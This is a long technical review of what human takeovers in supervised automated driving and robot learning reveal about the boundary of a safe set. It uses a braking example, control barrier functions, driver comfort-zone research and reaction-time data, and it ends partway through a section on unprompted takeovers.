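# What human takeovers reveal about the boundary of a safe set

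## What a safe set is and what a takeover records

Many automated machines run under the supervision of a person who can override them, such as a safety driver in a test car or an operator watching a robot arm learn a task. A takeover (also called an intervention or disengagement) occurs when this person overrides or stops the automatic controller. Takeovers tend to happen when something looks wrong, and they are easy to collect, so engineers have used them to label states as unsafe if the human took over and safe if the human watched and did nothing. A learning program can then draw a boundary between the two groups and treat it as the limit of safe operation. Whether the boundary marks such a limit depends on what "safe" means, which control theory defines exactly, and on what a takeover records.

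### The sets and the functions that describe them

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determine its condition at an instant, such as a car's position and speed. The control u is any command the controller can give within the limits of the motors or brakes. The dynamics x′ = f(x, u) give the rate at which the state changes.

The keep-out set K holds the states that count as failure in themselves, such as a collision. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, describe it with a function l that is negative on the failures and positive elsewhere:

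K = {x : l(x) < 0}

For a robot among obstacles, l can be the distance to the nearest one, counted as negative once the two overlap.

A state outside K may already be lost. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the case of a fast vehicle so close to an obstacle that its brakes cannot stop it in time: it has hit nothing yet, and it is bound to crash. The safe set Ω therefore looks ahead. It holds the states from which some available control can keep the system out of K for good:

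Ω = {x : some control signal u(·) gives l(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0}

An equivalent description uses a value function,

V(x) = max over u(·) of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) ]

which gives the worst moment of the future under the best possible control. The safe set is the region where V is zero or more, and its boundary, where V equals zero, is the true edge.

Now fix the controller. If π is the policy that currently runs the machine, the policy's safe set holds the states from which π, left alone, stays out of K:

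Ω_π = {x : l(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0 when u = π(x)}

The value function of a policy π, V_π(x), is the minimum of l along the one path that π produces. Since π is only one of the controls included in the maximum above, V_π never exceeds V, and Ω_π lies inside Ω. Yu and colleagues call these sets the "feasible set" of a policy and the "largest feasible set", and they reverse the signs, but the containment is the same. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) describes the difference as one between controlled invariance, where some controller exists that keeps the state in the set, and forward invariance, where the state stays in the set under one particular controller. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves that a policy's safe set is the largest collision-free set that the system never leaves under its nominal controller. The set excludes states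 that are collision-free now but already on a path into a collision.

In practice nobody hands the engineer Ω. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, note that the standard numerical method typically cannot go beyond systems with four state dimensions, and Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, count the missing knowledge of the largest safe set among the reasons for learning such sets from data. What a program learns is a boundary function h, positive inside the estimated safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside:

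estimated safe set = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

So far h is only a classifier. Nothing guarantees that a system inside the positive region can stay there. A control barrier function is a boundary function that carries this guarantee. In the definition of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, some control must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero, and on the edge itself some control must be able to stop the fall altogether. The version for discrete time steps in *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) is perhaps easier to picture: from any state with h(x) ≥ 0, some control must lead to a next state with h of at least (1 − α)h(x), where α is now a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the controller can always keep nine tenths of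 the present value.

If a control barrier function h is also negative on every failure state, the region where h is positive lies inside the true safe set but may not fill it. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) prove that the value function V_π of any policy is itself a control barrier function (up to sign), so a policy's safe set is a valid, if small, stand-in for Ω. They also explain that training on too small a guess of the safe set tends to produce a valid function with a needlessly small region. If the guess is too large, no valid function fits it, and the trained function accepts states that no control can keep safe. Because these errors are not equally serious, the direction of each distortion in the takeover signal matters as much as its size.

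### A car and a stationary obstacle

Everything that follows uses the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. The gap is d, the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at most a, and there is no room to steer around the obstacle. Stopping from speed v under full braking takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the safe set consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the true boundary is 25 m from the obstacle, and stopping takes 2.5 seconds.

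The matching boundary function is

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

which Chen and colleagues use, in slightly different notation, as their opening example. Its value has a plain meaning: it is the gap that remains after the car has stopped under full braking. While the driver brakes fully, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant, and the barrier condition holds everywhere in the safe set.

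Distance alone can't define the safe set. A rule that calls the car safe whenever d ≥ 0 includes states where the gap is zero and the car is still moving, when no finite braking force can prevent a collision. The rule also treats a 20 m gap as equally safe at any speed, although 20 m is too short to stop in from 20 m/s and more than enough from 5 m/s, where the car needs about 1.5 m.

Ames and colleagues derive the same function another way. They simulate one fixed evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking, from each state and record the lowest value that the safety measure reaches. The safe set of a policy that brakes fully at once is therefore the whole of Ω. Most automatic controllers have a smaller safe set. One that never brakes harder than 5 m/s² needs at least 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a state at that speed with the obstacle 30 m ahead is in the safe set but not in this policy's safe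 set. A controller that has not detected the obstacle will not brake for it, so no gap is long enough.

### From log to labels

A full takeover log records the time, the state, the automatic controller's proposed action and the human's replacement action at each step, along with the moment of release, when the human hands control back. *Q-OIL* (2026) kept nearly all of this in a study where eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. It recorded whole trajectories, including both the robot's and the human's actions.

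Turning a takeover log into labels is simple, but it discards much of the log. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential scheme, Expert Intervention Learning, which turns takeovers into constraints on the learner's value function. The system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the scheme as labelling states without a takeover good, and states from shortly before a takeover to shortly before the release bad. The bad label starts early to allow for slow human reactions. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) puts the states just before the takeover, the run-up, in a separate class and sets its length by the operator's average reaction time, about two seconds or fifteen robot actions. The choice of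 length matters, because a car at 20 m/s covers 40 m in two seconds, more than its whole braking distance. To get a safety boundary from such data, one then fits h to be negative on takeover states and run-ups and positive on uninterrupted states. Barrier learning from demonstrations uses a similar split. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) requires positive values on expert states and negative values on sampled points around them.

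Fitting a boundary to the log tends to leave out two entries, the proposed action and the release. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models a takeover as an event whose probability depends on the state and on what the controller is about to do there. That seems right for the car, since with 30 m to go a driver may well sit still if the controller is already braking hard and grab the wheel if it is accelerating. A boundary function of the state alone has to give both cases the same value. Even the richer model assumes that the human reacts to the present moment, and the paper treats reaction delay as a departure from that assumption. The release is a second judgement by the same person, that the controller can manage again. In robot manipulation, *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to step in when the robot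 has trouble entering a difficult part of the task and to hand back control once it is through.

Labelling a stretch without takeovers "safe" also has a weakness, because it treats inaction as approval. A supervisor may hold back because all is well or because they have not yet noticed an obstacle. *MILE* (2025) observes that earlier methods used various rules of thumb to give weight to these stretches, but none modelled why the expert had held back.

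### The takeover distance

For the car, everything that separates a logged takeover from the true edge fits into one line. Let D be the gap to the obstacle at the moment of the logged takeover, and let the automatic controller hold the speed steady until then. Then

D = v²/(2a) + margin − v × latency + noise

The first term is the true edge, 25 m in the running example. The margin is how far inside that edge, in metres, the driver decides to act. Latency is the time between the state that warrants a takeover and the logged takeover, during which the car travels at v metres per second. Noise is whatever varies between takeovers by the same driver at the same speed.

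Margin and latency shift the recorded takeover distance in opposite directions, so the average is misleading. Suppose the last possible moment to act is at 25 m, and a driver wants to act 30 m before that but takes over one second late, after travelling another 20 m. The log records the takeover at 25 + 30 − 20 = 35 m. The estimate is off by only 10 m because the errors from margin and latency partly cancel. With a latency of two seconds, the same driver would take over at 15 m, too late for braking to help.

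Separating the terms requires data from several speeds. This works in principle because the true edge grows with the square of the speed, the latency term grows in proportion to speed, and a fixed margin stays constant. But drivers may well keep their margin in seconds rather than metres. Margin and latency would then both be proportional to speed, and the log would show only the difference between them.

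### What a rescue proves

Suppose the driver takes over at 35 m, brakes fully and stops with 10 m to spare. The takeover state was safe, because the safe set is defined as the states from which some control keeps the car out of the keep-out set, and the driver's braking was such a control. The usual scheme nevertheless labels the state unsafe.

Chen and colleagues restate a theorem that makes the argument precise. It starts with a small set in which the system can certainly stay forever, such as the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle. It then adds every state from which a given controller reaches that set within a fixed time without touching the forbidden region. Some control can keep the system in this enlarged set forever too. A successful rescue that ends at a standstill follows such a path, so every state on it belongs to Ω, including those closer to the obstacle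 than the takeover state. The states before the takeover also belong to Ω, because the automatic controller's actions followed by the human's form one control signal that avoided failure. A rescued run therefore contains no state outside the safe set, and every negative label on it is wrong.

This is useful information, but it implies the opposite of the usual reading. In the braking example, a driver can stop in time only from D ≥ 25 m, so the shortest distance from which anyone has stopped in time is an upper limit on the true edge at that speed.

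A negative label can still be right about the policy's safe set. If the controller would have hit the obstacle on its own, the takeover state lies outside Ω_π. We cannot tell from the log whether it would have, because the takeover interrupted the run. Some takeovers are certainly unnecessary, meaning the controller would have avoided failure alone. McPherson and colleagues call these false positives and attribute them to the supervisor acting on a perceived safe set, which is the set of states the supervisor believes are safe given their own idea of how the robot moves.

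Even where the takeover was needed, the labels sit awkwardly on Ω_π. Yu and colleagues prove a consistency condition for the value function of a policy, which in the signs used here reads

V_π(x) = min{ l(x), V_π(x_next) }

where x_next is the state that π leads to one step later. As long as the system has not yet failed, a state is therefore safe under π exactly when its successor is. Take a controller that starts to brake 35 m from the obstacle, at 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 40 m, so it will hit the obstacle, and this was already true when the car was 100 m away. A driver who looks on at 100 m and takes over at 35 m produces one "safe" label and one "unsafe" label. Both states lie inside the safe set, and both lie outside the policy's safe set. The switch of labels in the middle of the run matches neither boundary.

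The labels could match a real change in three situations. An outside event may have occurred, such as a load falling off a lorry. The recorded state may omit something that changed, such as whether the controller has detected the obstacle. Or the engineer may use "unsafe" to mean that failure will follow within a few seconds. That is reasonable to want to know, but it defines a different set, whose boundary depends on the number of seconds chosen.

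A rescue shows only that the state could be saved under the disturbances that occurred, such as wind, road surface and the movements of others. McPherson and colleagues define V for the worst case, as the outcome of a contest in which the control acts to keep the system out of K and the disturbance, within stated bounds, acts to drive it in. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) likewise requires a policy that keeps the system safe under any disturbance. If the road could be wet, and braking then limited to 4 m/s², the worst-case boundary moves out to 50 m, and the driver who stopped from 35 m on a dry road started outside the robust safe set. Under a worst-case definition, the negative label might therefore be correct, but the takeover is not evidence that it is.

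A failed rescue does not prove that a state was outside Ω, because the proof requires every available control to fail and a crash shows only that one did. For example, a driver who takes over 27 m from an obstacle and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 m to stop and hits it, although full braking would have left 2 m to spare. Even after many failures, a more skilled driver might still have succeeded. A single successful rescue is enough to prove that a saving control exists for the disturbance the driver met. Near the edge of Ω, where the labels matter most, ordinary drivers probably fail often on both sides.

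Logged takeovers can occur away from the edge of the safe set for several reasons. People may take over while there is still ample room to stop because the approach feels uncomfortable. Cautious supervisors also leave a deliberate margin for what they cannot foresee. Latency offsets both effects by delaying the takeover, and at high speed it can push the takeover past the point where braking helps. Operators differ in all of these, so a boundary fitted to a pooled log may not describe any of them. Some takeovers are not prompted by danger. In the *Q-OIL* experiment, the robots were making less progress before takeovers than at other times, which suggests that people stepped in because the robot had stalled.

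## Early takeovers from discomfort and caution

A log does not show whether a driver took over early because of discomfort or caution. An uncomfortable driver takes over once the situation feels bad enough, while a cautious driver is uncertain about the danger and weighs the drawbacks of taking over against the harm of a crash. A driver who knew exactly where the last safe braking point was would have no reason to take over before it out of caution, but might still do so because they disliked speeding towards a wall.

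### The comfort zone and the safety zone

Psychologists described the discomfort threshold long before cars could drive themselves. In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) proposed that drivers compare two regions of road: the field of safe travel, which contains the paths open to the car, and the minimum stopping zone, which is the road it needs to stop. Driving begins to feel dangerous when the stopping zone nearly fills the field. On their account, drivers keep the ratio of field to stopping zone constant. When brakes improve, drivers learn the shorter stopping zone and keep the same relative margin, so in this theory better brakes do not make driving safer. With a ratio of 1.5, the driver in the running example would want 37.5 m of clear road at 20 m/s. Brakes that cut the stopping distance from 25 m to 20 m would reduce that to 30 m.

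Näätänen and Summala introduced the term comfort zone in 1974 for the region in which a driver feels at ease. *Quantifying drivers' comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries in left turn across path/opposite direction* (Bärgman, Smith and Werneke, 2015) builds on this idea and distinguishes several boundaries. A driver does not cross the comfort-zone boundary without an extra motive, such as being late or angry. With such a motive, the driver may go as far as the dread-zone boundary, which nobody crosses willingly. The safety-zone boundary is further out, where nothing the driver can do will prevent a crash, and it corresponds to the edge of the safe set. A takeover prompted by discomfort marks the comfort-zone boundary, which is well inside that edge.

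The match with the true edge of the safe set is only approximate. *A conceptual framework for requirement specification and evaluation of active safety functions* (Ljung Aust and Engström, 2011) starts from "situational control", the degree of control that driver and vehicle jointly exert over a traffic situation. *Improving the Evaluation Process for Active Safety Functions* (Ljung Aust, 2012) includes a drawing of the comfort-zone and safety-zone boundaries, with axes for the driver's attention to the road and the time gap to the vehicle ahead. A gap that is safe for an attentive driver may therefore be too short for one who is looking at a phone. The safe set Ω assumes the best available control, so it contains the driver's safety zone and is usually larger.

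Bärgman and colleagues tested how far the comfort boundary can move. They had 22 employees of two Swedish car-industry firms turn left on an airfield, across the path of a full-sized balloon car approaching at 50 km/h. Robots controlled the speed of the participant's car until about 20 m from the intersection, where the participant took full control and chose whether to turn first or wait. The researchers varied the time gap between runs and took each driver's last decision to go as the boundary. With the same car and intersection, people accepted shorter gaps and cornered harder when asked to drive as if late for a job interview than when asked to drive comfortably. They also rated the hurried turns as riskier (7.1 versus 5.1 on a 15-point scale). But the comfortable runs always came first, so practice may explain part of the shift. It is also doubtful whether the hurried runs reached a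 real second limit, since the study used only two sets of instructions and a stronger incentive might have produced a third.

The comfort boundary is also gradual. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) models the probability of high-risk behaviour as a curve and defines points on it. At the alertness point, the probability passes one half. At the neutral point, the curve has nearly flattened, with a slope of 0.05, and the comfort zone is the tail beyond. The paper justifies this slope by comparing it with the smallest differences people can notice, but a different value would move the boundary. Experience moves it too. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen argue that drivers act to avoid feeling any risk, and that habit shifts the level at which fear sets in until their margins are too short.

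As for what the driver sees, the useful cue is probably closer to time than to distance. Lee (1976), in *A theory of visual control of braking based on information about time-to-collision*, showed mathematically that the changing image of an obstacle carries information about time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. An obstacle of width w at distance s fills an angle of about w/s in the driver's view. If the gap closes at speed c, that angle grows at a rate of wc/s². Dividing the growth by the angle gives the looming, the relative rate at which the object grows in view:

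looming = c/s = 1/(time to collision)

The width cancels, so the driver doesn't need to know the obstacle's size, its distance or the car's speed. At 20 m/s and 60 m away, time to collision is 3 s and the image grows by a third per second. The formula does not contain the braking rate a, so an obstacle looms at the same rate on ice as on dry tarmac, although the true edge is in a very different place. Looming may not be the only cue. Summala's *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts* proposes a "multiple comfort model" in which drivers keep a set of factors within a comfortable range.

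### Caution as a decision under uncertainty

Suppose that the driver lets the car go on and that a crash follows with probability p. The expected cost is p times the cost of a crash. Taking over costs something for certain, such as effort, delay or a spoiled test run. It is the cheaper choice when

p > (cost of a takeover)/(cost of a crash)

Now let the driver at 20 m/s be unsure of the stopping distance, because load, tyres and road surface vary. The driver's belief is a normal distribution with a mean of 25 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The probability that the car can no longer stop within a gap d is then

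p(d) = 1 − Φ((d − 25)/5)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a takeover costs a hundredth of what a crash costs, the driver acts when p reaches 0.01. That happens 2.33 standard deviations before the expected edge, which is a margin of 11.6 m, with 36.6 m to go. A ratio of 1 to 1,000 gives 15.5 m and a ratio of 1 to 10 gives 6.4 m. At 1 to 2 the threshold is one half and the margin vanishes. If a takeover costs more than half as much as a crash, the driver acts after the expected edge.

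The margin is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on the costs. Doubling the uncertainty to 10 m doubles the margin to 23.3 m, even though the car is the same. Trust in the controller reduces the margin. At a cost ratio of 1 to 100, a supervisor who gives the controller a 90% chance of braking in time by itself faces a tenth of the risk and acts 6.4 m before the edge instead of 11.6 m, and at 98% the margin is zero.

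People seem to follow the cost-ratio rule roughly when they have time. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses of choices in route selection, overtaking and collision avoidance, then weighted the ratings by the automated system's accuracy to find the best choice in each case. In two simulator studies with 54 participants each, choices came close to this optimum when people had more than 3.5 s to decide. With less time, they made simple risk-averse choices, such as avoiding the collision whatever the system suggested. The participants were responding to a system's suggestions rather than deciding unprompted to take over, but the result still suggests that the rule fits supervisors better when they are unhurried than when they are startled.

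Instructions also affect when a supervisor takes over, because they change how the supervisor weighs intervening against waiting. Two supervisors of the same robot will draw different boundaries if one is told to step in whenever in doubt and the other is told to let the robot work. Researchers on collision warnings use this effect deliberately. In *Developing an inverse time-to-collision crash alert timing approach*, Kiefer, Leblanc and Flannagan asked drivers to brake or steer at the last second behind a dummy vehicle, and varied the intensity they asked for to separate normal from non-normal braking. The vehicle can have a similar influence. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that the vehicle's questions and prompts change the attention and expectations of the driver whose behaviour it then observes.

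### Takeovers on ordinary roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied 16,446 takeovers outside the laboratory by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The drivers were supervising assistance systems that control speed and steering. Each clip includes video and vehicle signals from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after. Nearly 10,000 clips showed turns, lane changes, or stops at lights or signs. Reviewers removed these and the unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In a blind relabelling of 325 clips, the labels agreed 79.4% of the time, so some planned manoeuvres probably remain.

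Most of these takeovers happened far from a collision. Where the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds before the takeover had a median of 12.8 s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that is a gap of 64 m. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, a deceleration of c²/(2s) = 0.2 m/s² is enough to avoid contact, and the brakes in the running example can deliver 8 m/s². A worst-case safe set would also have to allow for the vehicle ahead braking. Some of these drivers may have taken over for reasons unrelated to that vehicle.

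Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as a very short time to collision or very hard braking. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. Even in this group, the median peak deceleration was only 3.3 m/s², and 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². In 97 of the 323, the logged signals omitted, delayed or misrepresented a vehicle that was visible in the video, so the driver was reacting to a state that the log does not contain.

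The takeover was often not the most critical moment of the episode. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing at the switch-off, time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the switch-off. A scheme that labels the takeover state unsafe therefore labels a milder state than some the driver later passed through without harm. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 s, too short for the time stamp to explain this pattern.

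To describe how people respond, Wang and Zhou fitted a standard car-following law to 822 cases in which the driver stayed behind the same vehicle for at least five seconds after taking over. With the car's speed v in m/s and the gap s in metres, the fitted law reads

deceleration = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming

where the gap and the looming are those of 0.34 s earlier. For the same looming, people brake harder at higher speeds and at shorter gaps. On drivers left out of the fit, the simulated gap had a median error of 1.34 m over five seconds when the model received the real motion of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 m when it had to predict that motion. A rival formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, did about equally well, so the data support a response to looming without singling out this law.

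For a car travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind another vehicle and closing at 3 m/s, the law gives a deceleration of 0.7 m/s². That is about nine times the 0.075 m/s² needed to prevent contact. This suggests that human drivers start to correct an approach while they are still far from the boundary of the safe set.

The same law gives a standard for judging the automatic controller before the takeover. Wang and Zhou start from the state one second earlier, simulate how a human would have driven behind the same vehicle, and subtract the simulated looming from the actual looming. They call a positive result excess looming. In the example, if the controller holds its speed, a second later the gap is 57 m and the looming is 0.053 per second. A human who had slowed by 0.5 m/s by then would see a looming of 0.044, so the excess is 0.009 per second. This is between the median (0.0036) and the 90th percentile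 (0.0146) in the study's main sample, even though the collision is still 19 s away.

Wang and Zhou then compared takeovers with episodes in which the car closed on another vehicle and the system stayed on. They followed 1,887 episodes for up to three seconds each, and 308 ended in a takeover. After they adjusted for closing speed, current looming and other variables, an extra 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. The association is fairly robust and holds in a comparison within the same drive.

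Excess looming does little, however, to separate takeovers from ordinary driving. Models like this are often scored by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen moment before a takeover above a randomly chosen other moment, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding excess looming raised this score from 0.756 to 0.765. With the alarm threshold set to give false alarms in 5.3% of ordinary episodes, the model detected 48% of takeovers, and 29% of all takeovers at least one second ahead. Allowing false alarms in 11.6% of ordinary episodes raised the share detected to only 58%. Many takeovers began in states much like those in which other drivers did not take over, so a boundary function fitted to the same variables could not fully separate the two.

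The alarm rates cannot be converted into false alarms per hour of driving, because takeover episodes began at lower speeds than the others (a median of 17.2 m/s against 22.5 m/s) and Wang and Zhou chose the starting moments by different rules in the two groups. The data also do not show whether drivers took over out of discomfort or caution. A controller that brakes later than a human would may feel unpleasant, and it may also make the driver less confident that it will brake at all.

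### A set that is too small

A boundary fitted to early takeovers excludes states from which the car could still stop. At 20 m/s and a cost ratio of 1 to 100, the cautious driver's boundary is at 36.6 m, so a controller that stays within it loses 11.6 m of usable road.

Data from several speeds may not reveal the error. When a driver is unsure how well the brakes grip, the uncertainty in metres grows with the stopping distance. If it is always 20% of that distance, as in the example, the margin grows with the square of the speed, just as the edge does. The log is then identical to that of a perfectly informed driver whose car can brake at only 5.5 m/s². Gibson and Crooks's constant ratio and a dislike of hard braking both have the same effect. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) calculates the latest point at which a driver must brake or steer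 to avoid a crash within comfort limits, and notes that the same algorithms work with the vehicle's limits. At 20 m/s, a driver who will not brake harder than 3 m/s² must start braking at least 66.7 m from the obstacle.

It might seem that a set inside the true safe set can do no harm beyond waste. That depends on its shape. Suppose that drivers take over when time to collision reaches 3 s, so that the fitted boundary function is

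h(d, v) = d − 3v

Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v, and 3v shrinks at 3 × 8 = 24 m/s. Above 24 m/s, h falls even under full braking, so the barrier condition fails on the edge of the learned set. At 30 m/s with 90 m to go, the car is 33.75 m inside the true safe set, yet no control can keep it inside the learned one. A controller that must keep h positive would have no permitted action, even though the car is not in danger. The boundary of the "5.5 m/s² car" avoids this problem because braking at that rate holds its function constant.

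### Subtracting a fixed margin

Correcting for early takeovers by moving the fitted boundary closer to the obstacle requires knowing how many metres to move it. An engineer who knows the braking performance can compute that distance by comparing takeover distances with the true edge of the safe set, but then doesn't need takeovers to find the edge. Otherwise the distance has to come from another system, or from an experiment in which people act as late as they dare. Bärgman and colleagues suggest that such experiments measure the dread-zone boundary. That boundary still lies short of the edge by an unknown amount.

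A margin that is exactly right at one speed also fails at others. The table below follows two drivers. The first takes over at a time to collision of 3 s, which leaves a margin of 35 m at 20 m/s. The second is the cautious driver with a cost ratio of 1 to 100 and an uncertainty of 20%, whose margin at 20 m/s is 11.6 m. The correction subtracts each driver's 20 m/s margin at every speed.

| Speed | True edge | Takeover at 3 s | Minus 35 m | Cautious takeover | Minus 11.6 m |
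|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 30 m | −5 m | 9.2 m | −2.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 60 m | 25 m | 36.6 m | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 90 m | 55 m | 82.4 m | 70.8 m |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 120 m | 85 m | 146.5 m | 134.9 m |

At 10 m/s both corrected boundaries are negative, so a car about to touch the obstacle at that speed would count as safe. At 40 m/s the correction for the 3 s driver counts as safe 15 m of states from which the car can't stop, while the correction for the cautious driver is still 35 m too strict. A fixed margin in seconds is no better for the 3 s driver, because that driver's true margin falls from 2.4 s at 10 m/s to 1.1 s at 30 m/s.

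Real drivers follow neither rule exactly. Kiefer and colleagues developed a model from 3,536 last-second braking trials. In their model, drivers brake when inverse time to collision reaches a threshold that falls linearly with speed, so faster drivers start to brake with more time left before a collision. The *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Final Report*, on related tests in the United States, found support both for a model of this kind and for an older one based on the deceleration the situation requires. The two formulas may disagree outside the tested speeds, so an extrapolated margin depends on which one the engineer picks.

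The margin also changes with the scene and the test setting. *Personal space of autonomous car's passengers sitting in the driver's seat* (2018) describes experiments by Lubbe in which pedestrians crossed unexpectedly in front of drivers. In one experiment with 62 volunteers, drivers kept more space when the pedestrian walked faster, although the car needs the same distance to stop before the crossing point. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compared last-second judgements in a driving simulator with those on a closed course and found better agreement for hard braking than for normal braking. Where the two disagreed, the simulator drivers usually braked or steered earlier. A margin measured in such a simulator would be too large for the road, and subtracting it would put the boundary past the true edge.

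Such an overshoot is worse than the error the correction was meant to fix. The cautious driver's margin could be 11.6 m or zero, depending on costs and beliefs that the log does not record. An engineer who does not know them cannot safely subtract any margin. Where supervisors react slowly, even the uncorrected boundary may be too close to the obstacle.

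## Late takeovers from slow reactions

Takeover latency includes the time the supervisor takes to notice the problem, decide to act and move, plus the time the movement takes to pass the recording system's threshold.

### What the delay consists of

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides the human part of takeover time into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. In practice, the first stages can be hard to tell apart. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car and saw delays arise without prompting. Some supervisors did not react in time. Others saw the car slowly going wrong and may have waited to see whether it would recover. The logs can be identical in both cases, although only the first group was slow to notice.

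Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared conditions within the same experiments and found that a larger time budget added 1.35 s on average. They explain this with Summala's distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors or shifts in the seat before taking over. Part of the measured delay is therefore voluntary and shrinks when the danger is urgent.

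Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to bring their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process a takeover request. In their own comparisons, holding a device added 1.33 s. A safety driver whose hands rest on the wheel avoids most of this delay.

The last part of the latency depends on the rule the engineer chooses for logging a takeover. Many studies log one when the steering wheel has turned by 2° or the brake pedal has reached 10% of its travel, while others use a threshold on steering acceleration. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) distinguishes the first visible sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel, from the first deliberate steering or braking input. Using the first sign gives an earlier time for the same takeover, so latencies from two logs are comparable only if both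 use the same rule.

### Takeovers after an alarm

Latency is easiest to measure when the car issues a takeover request, because the request marks a definite start time. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s and a long tail of slow conditions. At 20 m/s, a car travels 54 m in 2.72 s, more than twice its braking distance.

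Road tests give much shorter times. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the disengagement reports that companies testing automated cars in California filed for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times; other companies stated upper limits such as "less than one second". The California rule measures reaction time from when the car alerts the driver to a technology failure.

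| Setting | Clock starts at | Observations | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a request (Zhang and colleagues) | the request | 486 condition averages | 2.75 s | 1.47 s |
| Experiments without a request (Zhang and colleagues) | the event on the road | 34 condition averages | 2.40 s | 1.08 s |
| Google test cars (Dixit and colleagues) | the alert | 165 takeovers | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
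| Mercedes-Benz test cars (Dixit and colleagues) | the alert | 487 takeovers | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

The standard deviations in the first two rows describe the spread between experimental conditions, so they leave out differences between individual takeovers. Those in the last two rows describe the spread between individual takeovers.

Test drivers probably react quickly because training and instructions keep them alert. The participants in the meta-analysis had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and many were reading or watching a film. Nearly all of them were in simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. The experimental averages are still somewhat too short because they leave out people who never responded.

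The slow tail of reaction times matters more for a boundary than the mean. On urban streets, the most common reaction time in the California data was about 0.37 s, less than half the mean of 0.83 s, so a minority of slow takeovers must pull the mean up. Liang and colleagues report the same skew across the literature. They also cite a larger set of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with an overall mean of 1.14 s and manufacturer averages from 0.83 s to 3.10 s. An engineer who uses the wrong company's latency could be wrong by more than two seconds, or 40 m at 20 m/s. Reaction times in the California reports also grew with the miles driven, so the figure changes within a company too.

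A takeover request may come too late for the driver to respond. In road tests with two production-style assistance systems, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* recorded requests on average 0.56 s before one car left its lane and 0.47 s before the other did. Even the average Google test driver would have reacted too late in both cases. With such systems, drivers can prevent a lane departure only by taking over before the request.

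### Unprompted takeovers and the visibility of danger

Without a takeover request, the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided, and the researcher has to decide when it began to measure the reaction time. Zhang and colleagues found that, within experiments, drivers took over 0.58 s faster with a request than without one. The raw averages in the table show the opposite, probably because experiments without a request more often used drivers who were already watching the road.

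In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured unprompted takeovers in a driving simulator. The automated car followed a bend until a constant steering error began without warning. The size of the error determined how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. The driver took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

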